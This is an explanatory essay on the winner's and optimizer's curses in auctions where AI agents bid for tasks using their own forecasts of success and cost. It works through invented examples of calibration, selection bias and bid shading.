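# The winner's curse when AI agents bid for tasks on their own performance forecasts

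## Auctions for tasks and the forecasts that AI agents bid with

In a task auction, several agents bid for a piece of work and a rule picks the one that will do it. The agents here are AI systems, mostly language models with access to tools. They base their bids on self-forecasts, which are their own estimates, made before the attempt, of their chance of success or of what the attempt will cost. These estimates can be too high or too low, so a rule that picks the best-looking bid tends to pick an agent that has erred in its own favour, and someone bears the loss. In one version of this, which auction theory calls the winner's curse, a bidder wins because its estimate was too optimistic and takes a loss because it had not allowed for that.

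Suppose a company wants a software bug fixed, and a working fix is worth $10 to it (all figures here are invented). Its program announces the task with a description of the bug, the tests a fix must pass and a deadline for bids. Agent A asks $4 and forecasts a 70% chance of success, agent B asks $5 and forecasts 90%, and agent C asks $3 and forecasts 50%. The company will pay only for a fix that passes, so it values each bid by subtracting the price from $10 and multiplying the result by the forecast chance of success. This gives $4.20 for A, $4.50 for B and $3.50 for C, so the company awards the task to B. B uses $4 of computing time and submits a patch. The company runs the tests and pays B's owner $5 if the patch passes. Otherwise, the owner receives nothing and loses the $4 spent on computing.

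B won because it forecast a 90% chance of completing the task. If B actually completes only 60% of comparable tasks, its bid was worth $3.00 to the company, and A was the better choice, assuming A's forecast was accurate.

### From sensor networks to language models

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposed a sequence of announcement, bids and award as a way for processors in a computer network to share work without a central controller. A processor with a task to hand out broadcasts a short description, the eligibility conditions, a list of what a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle processors rank the announcements they receive and bid. The announcing processor ranks the bids, sends an award and later receives a report with the result. In Smith's simulation of a sensor network that maps vehicle traffic, a bid consisted of the sensor node's position and a list of its instruments.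 It contained no price or odds of success, and the bidder had nothing to forecast because its position and equipment were already known.

*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) defines market-oriented programming as solving a resource allocation problem by computing the competitive equilibrium of an artificial economy, meaning the prices at which supply matches demand for every good. In Wellman's prototype, WALRAS, each good has its own auction. Programs that act as producers and consumers send the auction a curve giving the quantity they would buy or sell at each price, and the auction searches for the price at which the curves balance. When a price changes, some bids for other goods become outdated, so the programs revise them, and the process repeats until every market clears. A WALRAS producer computes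 its curve from a production function in its own code, so it is never wrong about what it can produce.

A language-model agent has no such function to consult. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) nevertheless make a serious argument for auctions in *MarketBench*, which tests whether AI agents forecast well enough to bid. They argue that an agent's fitness varies from task to task in ways that are hard to see from outside. Although the leading models are few and anyone can test them, they say, even a public architecture does not let anyone predict which tasks a model will complete or how much text it will generate on the way. An agent also comes with tools, surrounding software and data from its operator, and a buyer who is not the operator sees little of that.

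Their formal model has a cheap agent, a better but more expensive one, and success-contingent payment, which is due only if the agent completes the task correctly. If each agent could tell beforehand whether it was able to do the task, an unable agent would stay out and the task would go to the cheapest able one. To illustrate the possible gain with invented numbers, suppose a completed task is worth $10 and an attempt costs $1 for the cheap agent and $4 for the expensive one. Suppose also that only the cheap agent can do 20% of tasks, only the expensive one can do 30%, both can do 40%, and neither can do 10%. After running costs, always using the expensive agent yields an average of $3.00 per task, always using the cheap one yields $5.00, running both on every task yields $4.00, and the auction yields $7.20.

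That advantage comes entirely from the agents' information about their own performance. Fradkin and Krishnan concede that agents in practice neither have nor need perfect foresight. They argue that a modest signal is enough if it adds to what the buyer already knows; an agent that only restates its average record adds little.

### Prototypes and live marketplaces

Most systems that award tasks based on explicit estimates of success or value are still research prototypes. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) split a question into steps and auction each one. An agent's score is its forecast, raised to a power between 0 and 1, minus a weighted penalty based on price and speed. They identify overconfidence as the main obstacle and correct the forecasts before scoring them. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) let each agent buy a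 partly finished task from the previous agent, work on it and resell it. They also don't trust off-the-shelf models to value tasks, so they train a small separate network to do this for each agent.

Other prototypes add a judgement besides the bidder's own. In *IEMAS* (2026), which matches clients' tasks to agents, the platform maintains its own model for predicting how agents will perform. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), each bid is a plan of work, and a jury of all the agents, including the bidder, scores it. The testbed in *DIAGON* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) covers the most complete cycle of trade. Its 25 agents post tasks to one another, submit sealed prices with written proposals, do the work at their own expense, judge what they receive and pay for it. Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a trial that used forecasts to decide who got the work, but one operator chose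 the assignments and paid the running costs, and they say it is "not a real market".

Some marketplaces for AI agents are already live. The Cryptonomist (2026) described one of them, the NEAR AI Agent Market, in February 2026. Agents there compete for tasks such as code review, data analysis and translation, according to its operator, NEAR AI (2026). A bid consists of a price, a delivery time and a proposal, according to NEAR AI's *Agent Market Skill*, the instruction file for participating agents. When a bid wins, the buyer's money goes into escrow until the buyer accepts the work or a dispute ends. Another marketplace, OKX AI, opened in June 2026. Agents there can post work and pay only on delivery, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026).

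A NEAR bid has no field for a probability of success, but the agent's forecast is implicit in its price and in its decision to bid. Under the instruction file, workers should bid only on work they can finish. If an agent is paid only when it succeeds, it breaks even when its price equals its cost divided by its chance of success. An attempt that costs $4 needs a price of $4.44 if the chance is 90%, and $6.67 if the chance is 60%. An agent that overestimates its chance can therefore bid too low, and the buyer will see its bid as a bargain.

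### Auction formats

In a sealed-bid auction, no bidder sees the other bids before the award. Textbook auctions usually sell an object to the highest bidder. A buyer of work runs the auction in reverse and accepts the bid with the lowest price or, when bids also differ in quality, the best score. The company with the bug used the second method, called a scoring auction.

Under a first-price rule, the winner receives the price it asked. An agent with costs of $4 that asks $4 gains nothing by winning, so it asks for more, but each extra dollar lowers its chance of getting the job. Gemp and colleagues model this tradeoff in the reverse case, where agents pay for the right to work on a task. An agent that values the task at v bids a fraction ξ of v and gains (1 − ξ)v if it wins. A smaller ξ increases this gain but makes winning less likely.

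In a second-price, or Vickrey, auction, the lowest asking price wins, but the winner receives the second-lowest. An agent's price therefore determines whether it wins, but not how much it receives if it does. Suppose an agent is certain to complete a job that costs it $4. If the best rival asks $5, the agent wins and receives $5 by asking any price below that, while asking $6 would lose it the job and a $1 profit. If the best rival asks $3.50, the agent can win only by asking less than $3.50, and it would then lose 50 cents on the job. So asking $4 is never worse than asking any other price.

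The second-price rule removes an agent's reason to misstate its estimate, but it doesn't correct errors in the estimate. An agent that believes its costs are $3 when they are $4 will ask $3, win more often than it would with an accurate estimate, and lose money whenever the runner-up asked less than $4.

A reserve price is the most that the buyer will pay. It limits what a lone bidder can charge, and in a second-price auction it can take the place of a rival's bid. Fradkin and Krishnan use it this way in their simulated auctions, each of which has one agent and a randomly drawn reserve. The agent therefore has a reason to bid its break-even price.

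### Grading a forecast

An agent's self-forecasts can have good calibration but useless discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration means that forecasts match how often tasks succeed, so about 70% of the tasks that an agent forecasts at 70% succeed. Discrimination means that the agent gives higher forecasts to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The table shows three invented agents that attempt the same ten tasks and complete the same six.

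| | Outcome | Agent with one forecast for everything | Agent that sorts easy from hard | Agent that sorts, 20 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1–4 (easy) | success | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Task 5 (easy) | failure | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Tasks 6–7 (hard) | success | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks 8–10 (hard) | failure | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 60% succeed | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| ECE | | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
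| AUROC | | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration by grouping similar forecasts and averaging the gaps between each group's average forecast and its actual success rate, weighted by group size. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) warns that the result depends somewhat on how the forecasts are grouped.

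AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, takes every pair of one success and one failure and gives the share in which the success had the higher forecast. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) counts a tie as half, so an agent that gives every task the same forecast scores 0.5, the level of chance. For the two agents whose forecasts sort the tasks, 12 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, 10 are tied and 2 are in the wrong order. Counting each tie as half gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71.

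The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It combines the two qualities in one number. An agent that forecasts 60% every time scores 0.24 on these tasks. Telling easy tasks from hard ones lowers the score by 0.04, but forecasting 20 points too high raises it by 0.04, so an agent that does both also scores 0.24.

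Lin and colleagues point out that a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to distinguish the tasks that will succeed from those that will fail. Suppose an agent that forecasts 60% for every task bids, at equal prices, against a well-calibrated agent that forecasts 80% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. The first agent loses the easy tasks and wins the hard ones, of which it completes 40%. It is therefore overconfident by 20 percentage points on the tasks it wins, although it is not overconfident on average.

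*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found noticeably better calibration in the recent ones. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer service but not on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. The agents gave their confidence after attempting each task, whereas a bidder has to commit beforehand.

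### The buyer's loss and the bidder's loss

When an agent that has overestimated itself wins, both the buyer and the bidder can lose. The buyer gets fewer completed tasks than the agent forecast in its bid. A buyer who picks the option with the highest estimate and believes that estimate suffers what decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. The bidder, or its owner, can lose money on the work, and the term "winner's curse" refers to this loss. The payment rule determines how the losses are divided between buyer and bidder.

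In the opening example, agent B forecasts a 90% chance of success, but its true success rate is 60%. It asks for $5 and spends $4 per attempt. If the three bids stay fixed, B wins under each of the following rules.

| Payment to B | Buyer expects | Buyer gets on average | B expects | B gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 whatever the result | $4.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $2.50 whatever the result, $2.50 more on success | $4.25 | $2.00 | $0.75 | $0.00 |
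| $5 on success only | $4.50 | $3.00 | $0.50 | −$1.00 |

In every row the two shortfalls add up to $3, which is the overestimate of 30 percentage points times the $10 that a fix is worth. The bidder's share is the overestimate times the part of the price that depends on success, and the buyer bears the rest. Making payment depend on success shifts part of the loss to the bidder, which made the error, but here the buyer still bears half. The total assumes that a failed attempt is merely worthless, so the buyer loses more if a patch passes the tests but breaks something else.

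Real arrangements fall between these rows. Liu and colleagues guarantee the contractor half of its price and let the buyer decide on the rest, which resembles the middle row, except that their buyers must judge the work without seeing its true score. On the NEAR marketplace, the money leaves escrow when the buyer accepts the work, so the bidder carries more of the risk, including the risk that the buyer misjudges the work. Where a single company owns all the agents and pays their running costs, as in Fradkin and Krishnan's trial, that company bears both losses, whatever the agents' accounts show.

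## Why the highest forecast tends to be an overestimate

Agent B was overconfident by assumption in the opening example, but a buyer who takes the highest forecast should expect an overestimate even when no bidder tends to exaggerate. Suppose three agents each complete 60% of a certain kind of task, and their forecasts vary from task to task but average 60%, with errors as often too low as too high. If the forecasts for one task are 52%, 61% and 71%, the buyer chooses the agent that forecast 71%. Over many tasks, the winning forecasts average well above 60%, but the winners still complete only 60% of the tasks.

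Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Following Harrison and March (1984), they use "postdecision surprise" to mean the chosen option's actual value minus its estimated value. They show that this surprise is negative on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

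The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, fits it into one line. Call the agent with the highest forecast the winner, and the agent with the highest true chance of success the best agent. They may or may not be the same. The winner's forecast is at least as high as the best agent's, or it would not have won. The winner's true chance is no higher than the best agent's. It follows that

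winner's forecast − winner's true chance ≥ best agent's forecast − best agent's true chance.

The right-hand side averages zero, because the best agent's forecast is unbiased and the forecasts don't affect which agent is best. The left-hand side, the buyer's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more, and it averages more than zero if another agent sometimes outbids the best one. The argument doesn't require the errors to be independent, normally distributed or equally large.

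### How large the overestimate gets

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim works through, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option gets 0.85 less than estimated, on average. The overestimate grows in proportion to the standard deviation. If the forecasts of three equally good agents have such errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the winner's forecast is 8.5 points too high on average.

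The winning forecast is more likely to be an overestimate when there are more bidders, because it is too low only when every forecast is too low. With three equally good bidders the chance of that is 1 in 8, with five it is 1 in 32, and with ten it is 1 in 1,024. The winner's expected overestimate also grows, from 0.56 standard deviations with two bidders to 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. It then grows more slowly, reaching 2 with about thirty bidders.

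Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. When one agent is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins on merit, and its forecast is unbiased. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options whose true values were equally spaced, but a mistake in their simulation made the disappointment shrink much too quickly as that distance grew. They replaced the figures in *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007), but the wrong ones still appear elsewhere, for instance in Ben-Haim's notes. The table converts both sets of figures to the case of three agents whose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 points.

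| Gap between neighbouring agents' true success rates | Winner's expected overestimate, corrected | Same, as first published | Chance that the best agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 33% |
| 10 points | 5.4 points | 2.2 points | 73% |
| 20 points | 2.1 points | 0.5 points | 92% |
| 30 points | 0.7 points | 0.0 points | 98% |

With a gap of 10 points, the buyer still picks a weaker agent about one time in four, and the winner's forecast is more than 5 points too high.

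In the top row, the disappointment is largest even though the buyer can't choose badly, because all the agents are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates overestimation from regret for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one that did best. The overestimate is the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its own true value, and the regret is how much the company loses because the winner is not the best option. The overestimate equals the regret plus the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option, so a large overestimate can occur with little or no regret.

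*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) likewise places the error in the valuation, not the decision. Choosing the highest forecast may be the most sensible thing the buyer can do given the available information. The buyer is harmed when something else depends on the forecast being accurate. For example, it might agree to a fixed fee that only a 70% chance of success would justify, or turn away a human engineer who would have done the job more reliably.

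People do not seem to correct for this overestimate unprompted. In four studies with students and managers, *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* found that participants were overoptimistic about the options they chose. The effect was stronger when there were many options, when they were close in value and when their values were more uncertain. A program makes the same mistake if it ranks bids by their stated forecasts and budgets for the winning forecast without adjusting it.

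### Errors in cost estimates

The same selection affects costs in the opposite direction, because the buyer tends to choose agents that have underestimated their costs. Suppose the buyer pays agents only on success, and each agent asks for its break-even price. The buyer then expects to pay an agent its estimated cost on average, so if a completed task is worth $10, the apparent gain from a bid is $10 times the forecast, minus that cost. For an agent with a forecast of 60% and a cost of $4, the apparent gain is $2. If the agent forecasts 90% instead, the apparent gain rises to $5, partly because the agent looks more reliable and partly because it asks for less money.

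Errors in the forecast and the cost estimate both contribute to the overestimate. Suppose five equally good agents make independent errors with standard deviations of 10 points in the forecast and 50 cents in the cost, and ten points are worth $1 to the buyer. The error in the apparent gain then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or $1.12. On average, the buyer overvalues the winning bid by 1.16 times that, about $1.30, of which roughly $1.04 comes from the forecast and 26 cents from the cost.

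### Unbiased forecasts and calibrated ones

An unbiased forecast can be badly calibrated. The three agents that complete 60% of their tasks are unbiased, since their forecasts average 60%. But they complete 60% of the tasks they forecast at 71% and the same share of those they forecast at 52%. A calibrated agent in their position would forecast 60% every time. Shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards the average, can calibrate unbiased forecasts.

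The winner's forecast is correct on average if it is calibrated given everything that determines who wins, including the rival bids. An agent calibrated only on its own record can still fall short of its forecasts on the tasks it wins, like the earlier agent that forecast 60% for every task and won only the hard ones.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case outside auctions. A statistical model that is accurate and calibrated on historical data predicts how well each treatment will work. An analyst picks the treatment with the best prediction, but data on that treatment are sparse, the model is wrong about it, and none of the predicted benefit is real. Similarly, an agent's good average score on past tasks gives a buyer little assurance about the unusual tasks on which it outbids everyone else.

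### Lasting differences in confidence

The errors discussed so far are random, so they favor a different agent each time. Language models also differ in their general level of confidence. An agent whose forecasts are always 20 points too high has an advantage in every auction it enters, so it will keep winning.

A simple model shows how much of a winning forecast to put down to skill and how much to confidence. Write each agent's forecast as

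forecast = skill + bias,

where skill is the agent's true success rate and bias is the amount by which it overestimates itself. Let both vary from agent to agent, independently and following normal distributions, with standard deviation s for skill and b for bias. The average bias can be anything. It is probably positive: in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its success rate on 1,140 coding tasks before attempting them.

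Variances of independent quantities add, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of √(s² + b²). Let d be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is, as before, 0.85 for three draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. On average, the highest of n forecasts exceeds the mean forecast by d·√(s² + b²).

This excess has to come from skill, from bias or from both. Under the assumptions, an agent whose forecast is a given distance above average owes, on average, the fraction s²/(s² + b²) of that distance to skill and the fraction b²/(s² + b²) to bias. The buyer sees only the forecasts, so choosing the highest one does not change the split. Multiplying the excess by each fraction gives two results:

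- The winner's expected skill advantage over the average bidder is d·s²/√(s² + b²).
- The winner's expected overestimate, beyond that of the average bidder, is d·b²/√(s² + b²).

Suppose five bidders vary little in skill and a lot in confidence, with s = 0.05 and b = 0.15, so √(s² + b²) is 0.158. The winner is 1.16 × 0.0025 / 0.158 = 0.018 more skilled than average, or about 2 points, and it overestimates itself by 1.16 × 0.0225 / 0.158 = 0.165 more than average, or about 17 points. If the average bidder completes 50% of tasks and forecasts 60%, the winner forecasts about 78% and completes about 52%.

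The most skilled of the five agents would have completed about 56%. In Berman and colleagues' terms, the regret is 4 points and the winner's full overestimate is about 27 points. Believing the 78% forecast hurts the buyer much more than picking the wrong agent.

The outcome depends heavily on which of the two spreads is larger. The table keeps five bidders and changes the spreads.

| Spread of skill (s) | Spread of bias (b) | Winner's skill above average | Winner's overestimate above average | Best bidder's skill above average |
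|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15 points | 1.8 points | 16.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 points | 10 points | 8.2 points | 8.2 points | 11.6 points |
| 15 points | 5 points | 16.5 points | 1.8 points | 17.4 points |

The auction selects mostly for overconfidence when confidence varies more than skill, and mostly for skill when the reverse is true. The buyer obtains a fraction s/√(s² + b²) of the advantage that perfect knowledge of the agents would have given, which is 32% in the top row and 95% in the bottom row. This fraction is also the correlation between forecast and skill.

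Extra bidders raise d, which multiplies both the winner's skill advantage and its extra overestimate. In the top row, going from five bidders to ten increases the skill advantage from 1.8 to 2.4 points and the extra overestimate from 16.5 to 21.9 points. The buyer gets a slightly better winner, but for each point of real improvement, the winning forecast overstates the winner's ability by another nine points.

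The formulas apply when the buyer ranks agents by forecast alone, at equal prices. They leave out the 100% ceiling, which matters when many agents forecast close to certainty. Temporary noise with standard deviation e adds e² to s² and b² under the square root, which reduces the winner's expected skill advantage. The noise also adds its own overestimate of d·e²/√(s² + b² + e²). The distinction between noise and lasting bias matters to the buyer because a lasting bias shows up in the agent's record, while noise changes with every task.

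The assumption most likely to fail is that skill and bias are independent. If weaker agents tend to be more overconfident, with a correlation of r between skill and bias, then the winner's expected skill advantage becomes

d·(s² + r·s·b)/√(s² + b² + 2·r·s·b).

When r is below −s/b, the winner is on average less skilled than a bidder drawn at random, so the buyer would do better to choose at random. With s = 0.05 and b = 0.15, the threshold is a correlation of −0.33. At −0.5, the winner among five bidders is about 1 point worse than the average bidder and overestimates itself by 16 points more.

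*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the gap between stated confidence and accuracy for 12 models on standard tasks. The gaps range from −3 to 41 points, with a standard deviation of about 12, and the three largest belong to small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An auction open to cheap small models as well as large ones would have bidders whose gaps vary this widely, but an auction among a few leading models might not.

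### When some agents' forecasts are noisier than others'

In the equal-noise examples, a weaker agent needed a lucky forecast error to beat a stronger one, and both were equally likely to get one. When forecast errors differ in size, the agents with larger errors are more likely to overestimate their performance by a large amount. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, describes how a more uncertain charity can rank above a better one.

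In an invented example, one agent completes 70% of its tasks and always forecasts 70%. A second agent completes 60%, but forecasts 80% on a random half of tasks and 40% on the other half, so its forecasts are unbiased on average. If the buyer always picks the higher forecast, the second agent wins half the tasks, each time with a forecast 20 points too high. The buyer's completion rate is then 65%, compared with 70% if it had used only the first agent.

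If four more agents like the second one join the bidding, with independent errors, the steady agent keeps a task only when all five of the others forecast 40%, which occurs once in 32 tasks. The buyer then gets a completion rate of just over 60%. Although no agent is overconfident on average, competition has removed almost all the benefit of having a better agent available. A buyer therefore needs to know how reliable each agent's forecasts are, as well as how high they tend to run.

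### Selection before the bid

The same mechanism may inflate an agent's forecast before it bids. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) considers rational agents who start with different beliefs about which actions will succeed. Each agent takes the action it considers most likely to succeed, so it is more likely to choose an action whose chances it has overestimated than one whose chances it has underestimated. This makes it overoptimistic about the action it chooses, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

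Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005), in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*, point out that in the model, each agent thinks its own choice is at least as good as everyone else's and that the others overestimate their chances. They also note that the optimism grows with the number of available projects and the spread of beliefs about them, which correspond to the number of options and the size of the errors in Smith and Winkler's examples.

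When an AI agent considers several ways of doing a task and bids on the most promising one, it selects for overestimates before the auction does so again. Suppose five agents each consider three plans, all 15 plans have the same true chance of success, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each agent's forecast for its chosen plan is already 8.5 points too high on average. The buyer then picks the highest of the five forecasts, which is the highest of all 15 estimates and is 17 points too high on average. An agent that searches a marketplace for the tasks it expects to do best adds another round of selection.

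### Errors that bidders share

The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but doubtful for agents that share a base model. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share an input. For example, all plans for developing an oil field may rest on one estimate of how much oil it holds. Similarly, several agents may misjudge a piece of software in the same way because they all miss the same complication.

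Shared errors reduce the selection effect. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, two equally good options each get an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option is overestimated on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. If the errors are normally distributed with equal standard deviations and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the winner's expected overestimate among equally good bidders is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. A correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half, which with five bidders means a drop from 1.16 standard deviations to 0.58.

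An error that all the agents share remains in the winning forecast. If every agent on a given base model overestimates its chances by 20 points, so does the winner, and selecting the highest forecast can add to that overestimate. The buyer can't detect the shared error by comparing bids, because it shifts them all by the same amount.

Even if the errors that agents share average zero, the buyer can end up with overestimates on the tasks it awards when it can decline to award others. Suppose five identical agents each complete 60% of tasks, and all of them forecast an 80% chance of success on a random half of the tasks and 40% on the other half. A buyer that awards a task only if some agent forecasts at least 70% will award exactly the tasks on which all five forecasts are 20 points too high. Because the agents' forecasts are identical, choosing among agents has no effect, and the overestimate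 comes from selecting tasks by their forecasts.

Copies of one agent have the same skill, so s is zero and their forecasts differ only because of chance or prompting. If five copies give forecasts that vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest is about 6 points above the average, but the buyer gains no skill by choosing it. An owner who enters several copies gets more chances at a high forecast.

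Overlap between language models' errors is better documented for their answers than for their self-forecasts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two multiple-choice leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer on both leaderboards, and between models with the same architecture where the data allowed a comparison. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for shared developer and architecture, so a buyer who invites only the strongest models from different companies may find their errors less varied than expected.

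Some of the overlap in models' mistakes on multiple-choice tests may have little to do with knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. This doesn't overturn the result from Kim and colleagues, who measured something different, but it is a reason not to treat every shared mistake as a shared gap in ability.

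*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is closer to bidding, because its models had to state probabilities. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three models leaned towards "yes". The correlation probably overstates how much their judgement overlaps. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. A surprising event therefore pushes their errors in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. Agents in a task auction forecast their own success, and one may succeed where another fails. The shared lean towards "yes" matters more to a buyer, because selecting among the three models would not have removed it.

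## Why winning loses money for a bidder who ignores what winning reveals

A buyer who believes the winning forecast ends up disappointed. The winning agent can also lose money if it trusted its own forecast when pricing its bid. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described this problem in 1971 after studying the low returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) retells their argument in *The Winner's Curse*.

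Suppose a tract is worth $10 million to whichever company drills it. Five companies get estimates from their experts, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $7 million and $13 million. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the five averages $12 million. If every company bids 90% of its estimate, the winner pays $10.8 million on average and loses $800,000. The more companies bid, the further the highest estimate tends to be above the tract's value. Capen and his co-authors wrote that a company should feel ill after winning a tract against 50 others.

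Real bids for oil differ by far more than this. The engineers reported that the highest serious bid for a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest. In a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler notes that such gaps fit the winner's curse but don't prove that anyone bid irrationally.

Thaler uses "winner's curse" both for an outright loss and for a profit smaller than the winner expected. The second case resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the bidder, rather than the buyer, gets less than it expected. The winner loses money when its price doesn't include enough margin to cover the error in its estimate.

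### When the lowest estimate wins

The oil tract has a common value, which means it is worth the same amount to every bidder, though none of them knows exactly how much. A task can likewise have a common cost, and the bidder with the lowest estimate then tends to win.

Suppose a job would cost any agent $4, and each of n agents makes an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within a distance e of the true cost. The n estimates divide this interval, which has a width of 2e, into n + 1 gaps with the same average width, 2e/(n + 1). The lowest estimate is on average one gap above the bottom of the interval, so it falls short of the true cost by

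e − 2e/(n + 1) = e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

In an auction that sells to the highest bidder, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by the same amount. If e is $1.50 and five agents bid for a job, the lowest estimate falls short of the true cost by an average of $1.00. If each agent asks for exactly what it estimates, the winner is paid $3.00 on average and loses an average of $1.00 per job.

An agent can't tell beforehand whether its estimate is the lowest. But its price matters only if it wins, and if all the agents use the same pricing rule, it wins only when its estimate is the lowest. So it can price the job as if its estimate were the lowest, by adding e(n − 1)/(n + 1) to it. Bidding more cautiously than one's estimate suggests, to allow for what winning would reveal, is called bid shading.

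That correction only lets the agent break even. Wilson (1977) and Milgrom and Weber (1982) worked out the equilibrium, in which no bidder could gain by changing only its own bidding rule. *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* (Ngangoué and Schotter, 2022) gives the formula for evenly spread errors. Under a first-price rule, a bidder shades by almost exactly e, unless its estimate is close to the edge of the possible range. In the task auction, this means adding $1.50 to the estimate. The table shows how that $1.50 splits between the correction and profit.

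| Bidders | Average lowest estimate for a $4 job | Markup needed to break even | Average profit from a $1.50 markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $3.25 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 5 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 10 | $2.77 | $1.23 | $0.27 |

Thaler points out that extra rivals have two opposing effects on a bid. An agent has to bid more aggressively to win, but winning against more rivals is a sign of a larger error, so the agent also has reason to bid more cautiously. In this example the two effects cancel out, so the markup stays the same while the profit shrinks.

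A second-price rule reduces the loss because the winner is paid the second-lowest bid. If the five agents bid their estimates, the winner receives $3.50 on average and loses 50 cents instead of $1.00. An agent that knew its cost would do best to bid that cost, but bidding an estimate is not the best policy. In equilibrium, each agent bids what the job would cost on average if its estimate were tied for the lowest. Here that means adding 90 cents to its estimate, and the winner makes a profit of 40 cents on average.

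### Shared difficulty and private ability

Most tasks have both common and private sources of cost. An ambiguous specification or an undocumented dependency makes a software task harder for every agent. An agent's tools, its training on similar code and the price it pays for computing affect only that agent. When a rival asks for more money, it may have noticed a problem that every agent would face, or it may be more expensive to run.

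The common part can hurt even a well-calibrated agent. Suppose half of all tasks are straightforward and the other half contain a hidden complication. Every agent completes 90% of the straightforward tasks but only 10% of the complicated ones. Each agent inspects a task before bidding, and its judgment of whether there is a complication is correct 75% of the time, independently of the other agents' judgments. An agent that sees no complication forecasts a 70% chance of success, because 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. That forecast is perfectly calibrated over all the tasks the agent inspects.

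When five such agents bid at equal prices, with ties broken at random, an agent that forecasts 70% on a straightforward task wins it only 27% of the time, because most rivals also see no complication. On a complicated task, most rivals see the complication, so an agent that misses it wins 61% of the time. Of all the tasks an agent wins with a 70% forecast, it therefore completes only 55%, because 43% of them have a complication.

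If an attempt costs $4 and the buyer pays only for success, an agent that trusts its 70% forecast calculates a break-even price of $5.71. If it succeeds on only about 55% of the tasks it wins, it loses 84 cents per attempt at that price. A bidder that allows for what winning reveals would calculate a break-even price of $7.22.

If complications were private instead, so that a task that causes trouble for one agent is no more likely to cause trouble for another, rival bids would contain no information about the agent's own chances. The agent would complete 70% of the tasks it won with a 70% forecast, so it would need no correction beyond ordinary calibration. We can tell these two cases apart from an agent's record on the tasks it has won, but not from its record over all tasks.

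### Careful bidders and careless rivals

Thaler, citing Cox and Isaac (1984), writes that the curse can't occur if all bidders are rational. The winner still has the most optimistic estimate, but it has already allowed for that in its price, so on average it earns what it expected. A rational bidder in the example would base its price on a 55% chance of success, even though it estimated 70% from its own inspection of the task.

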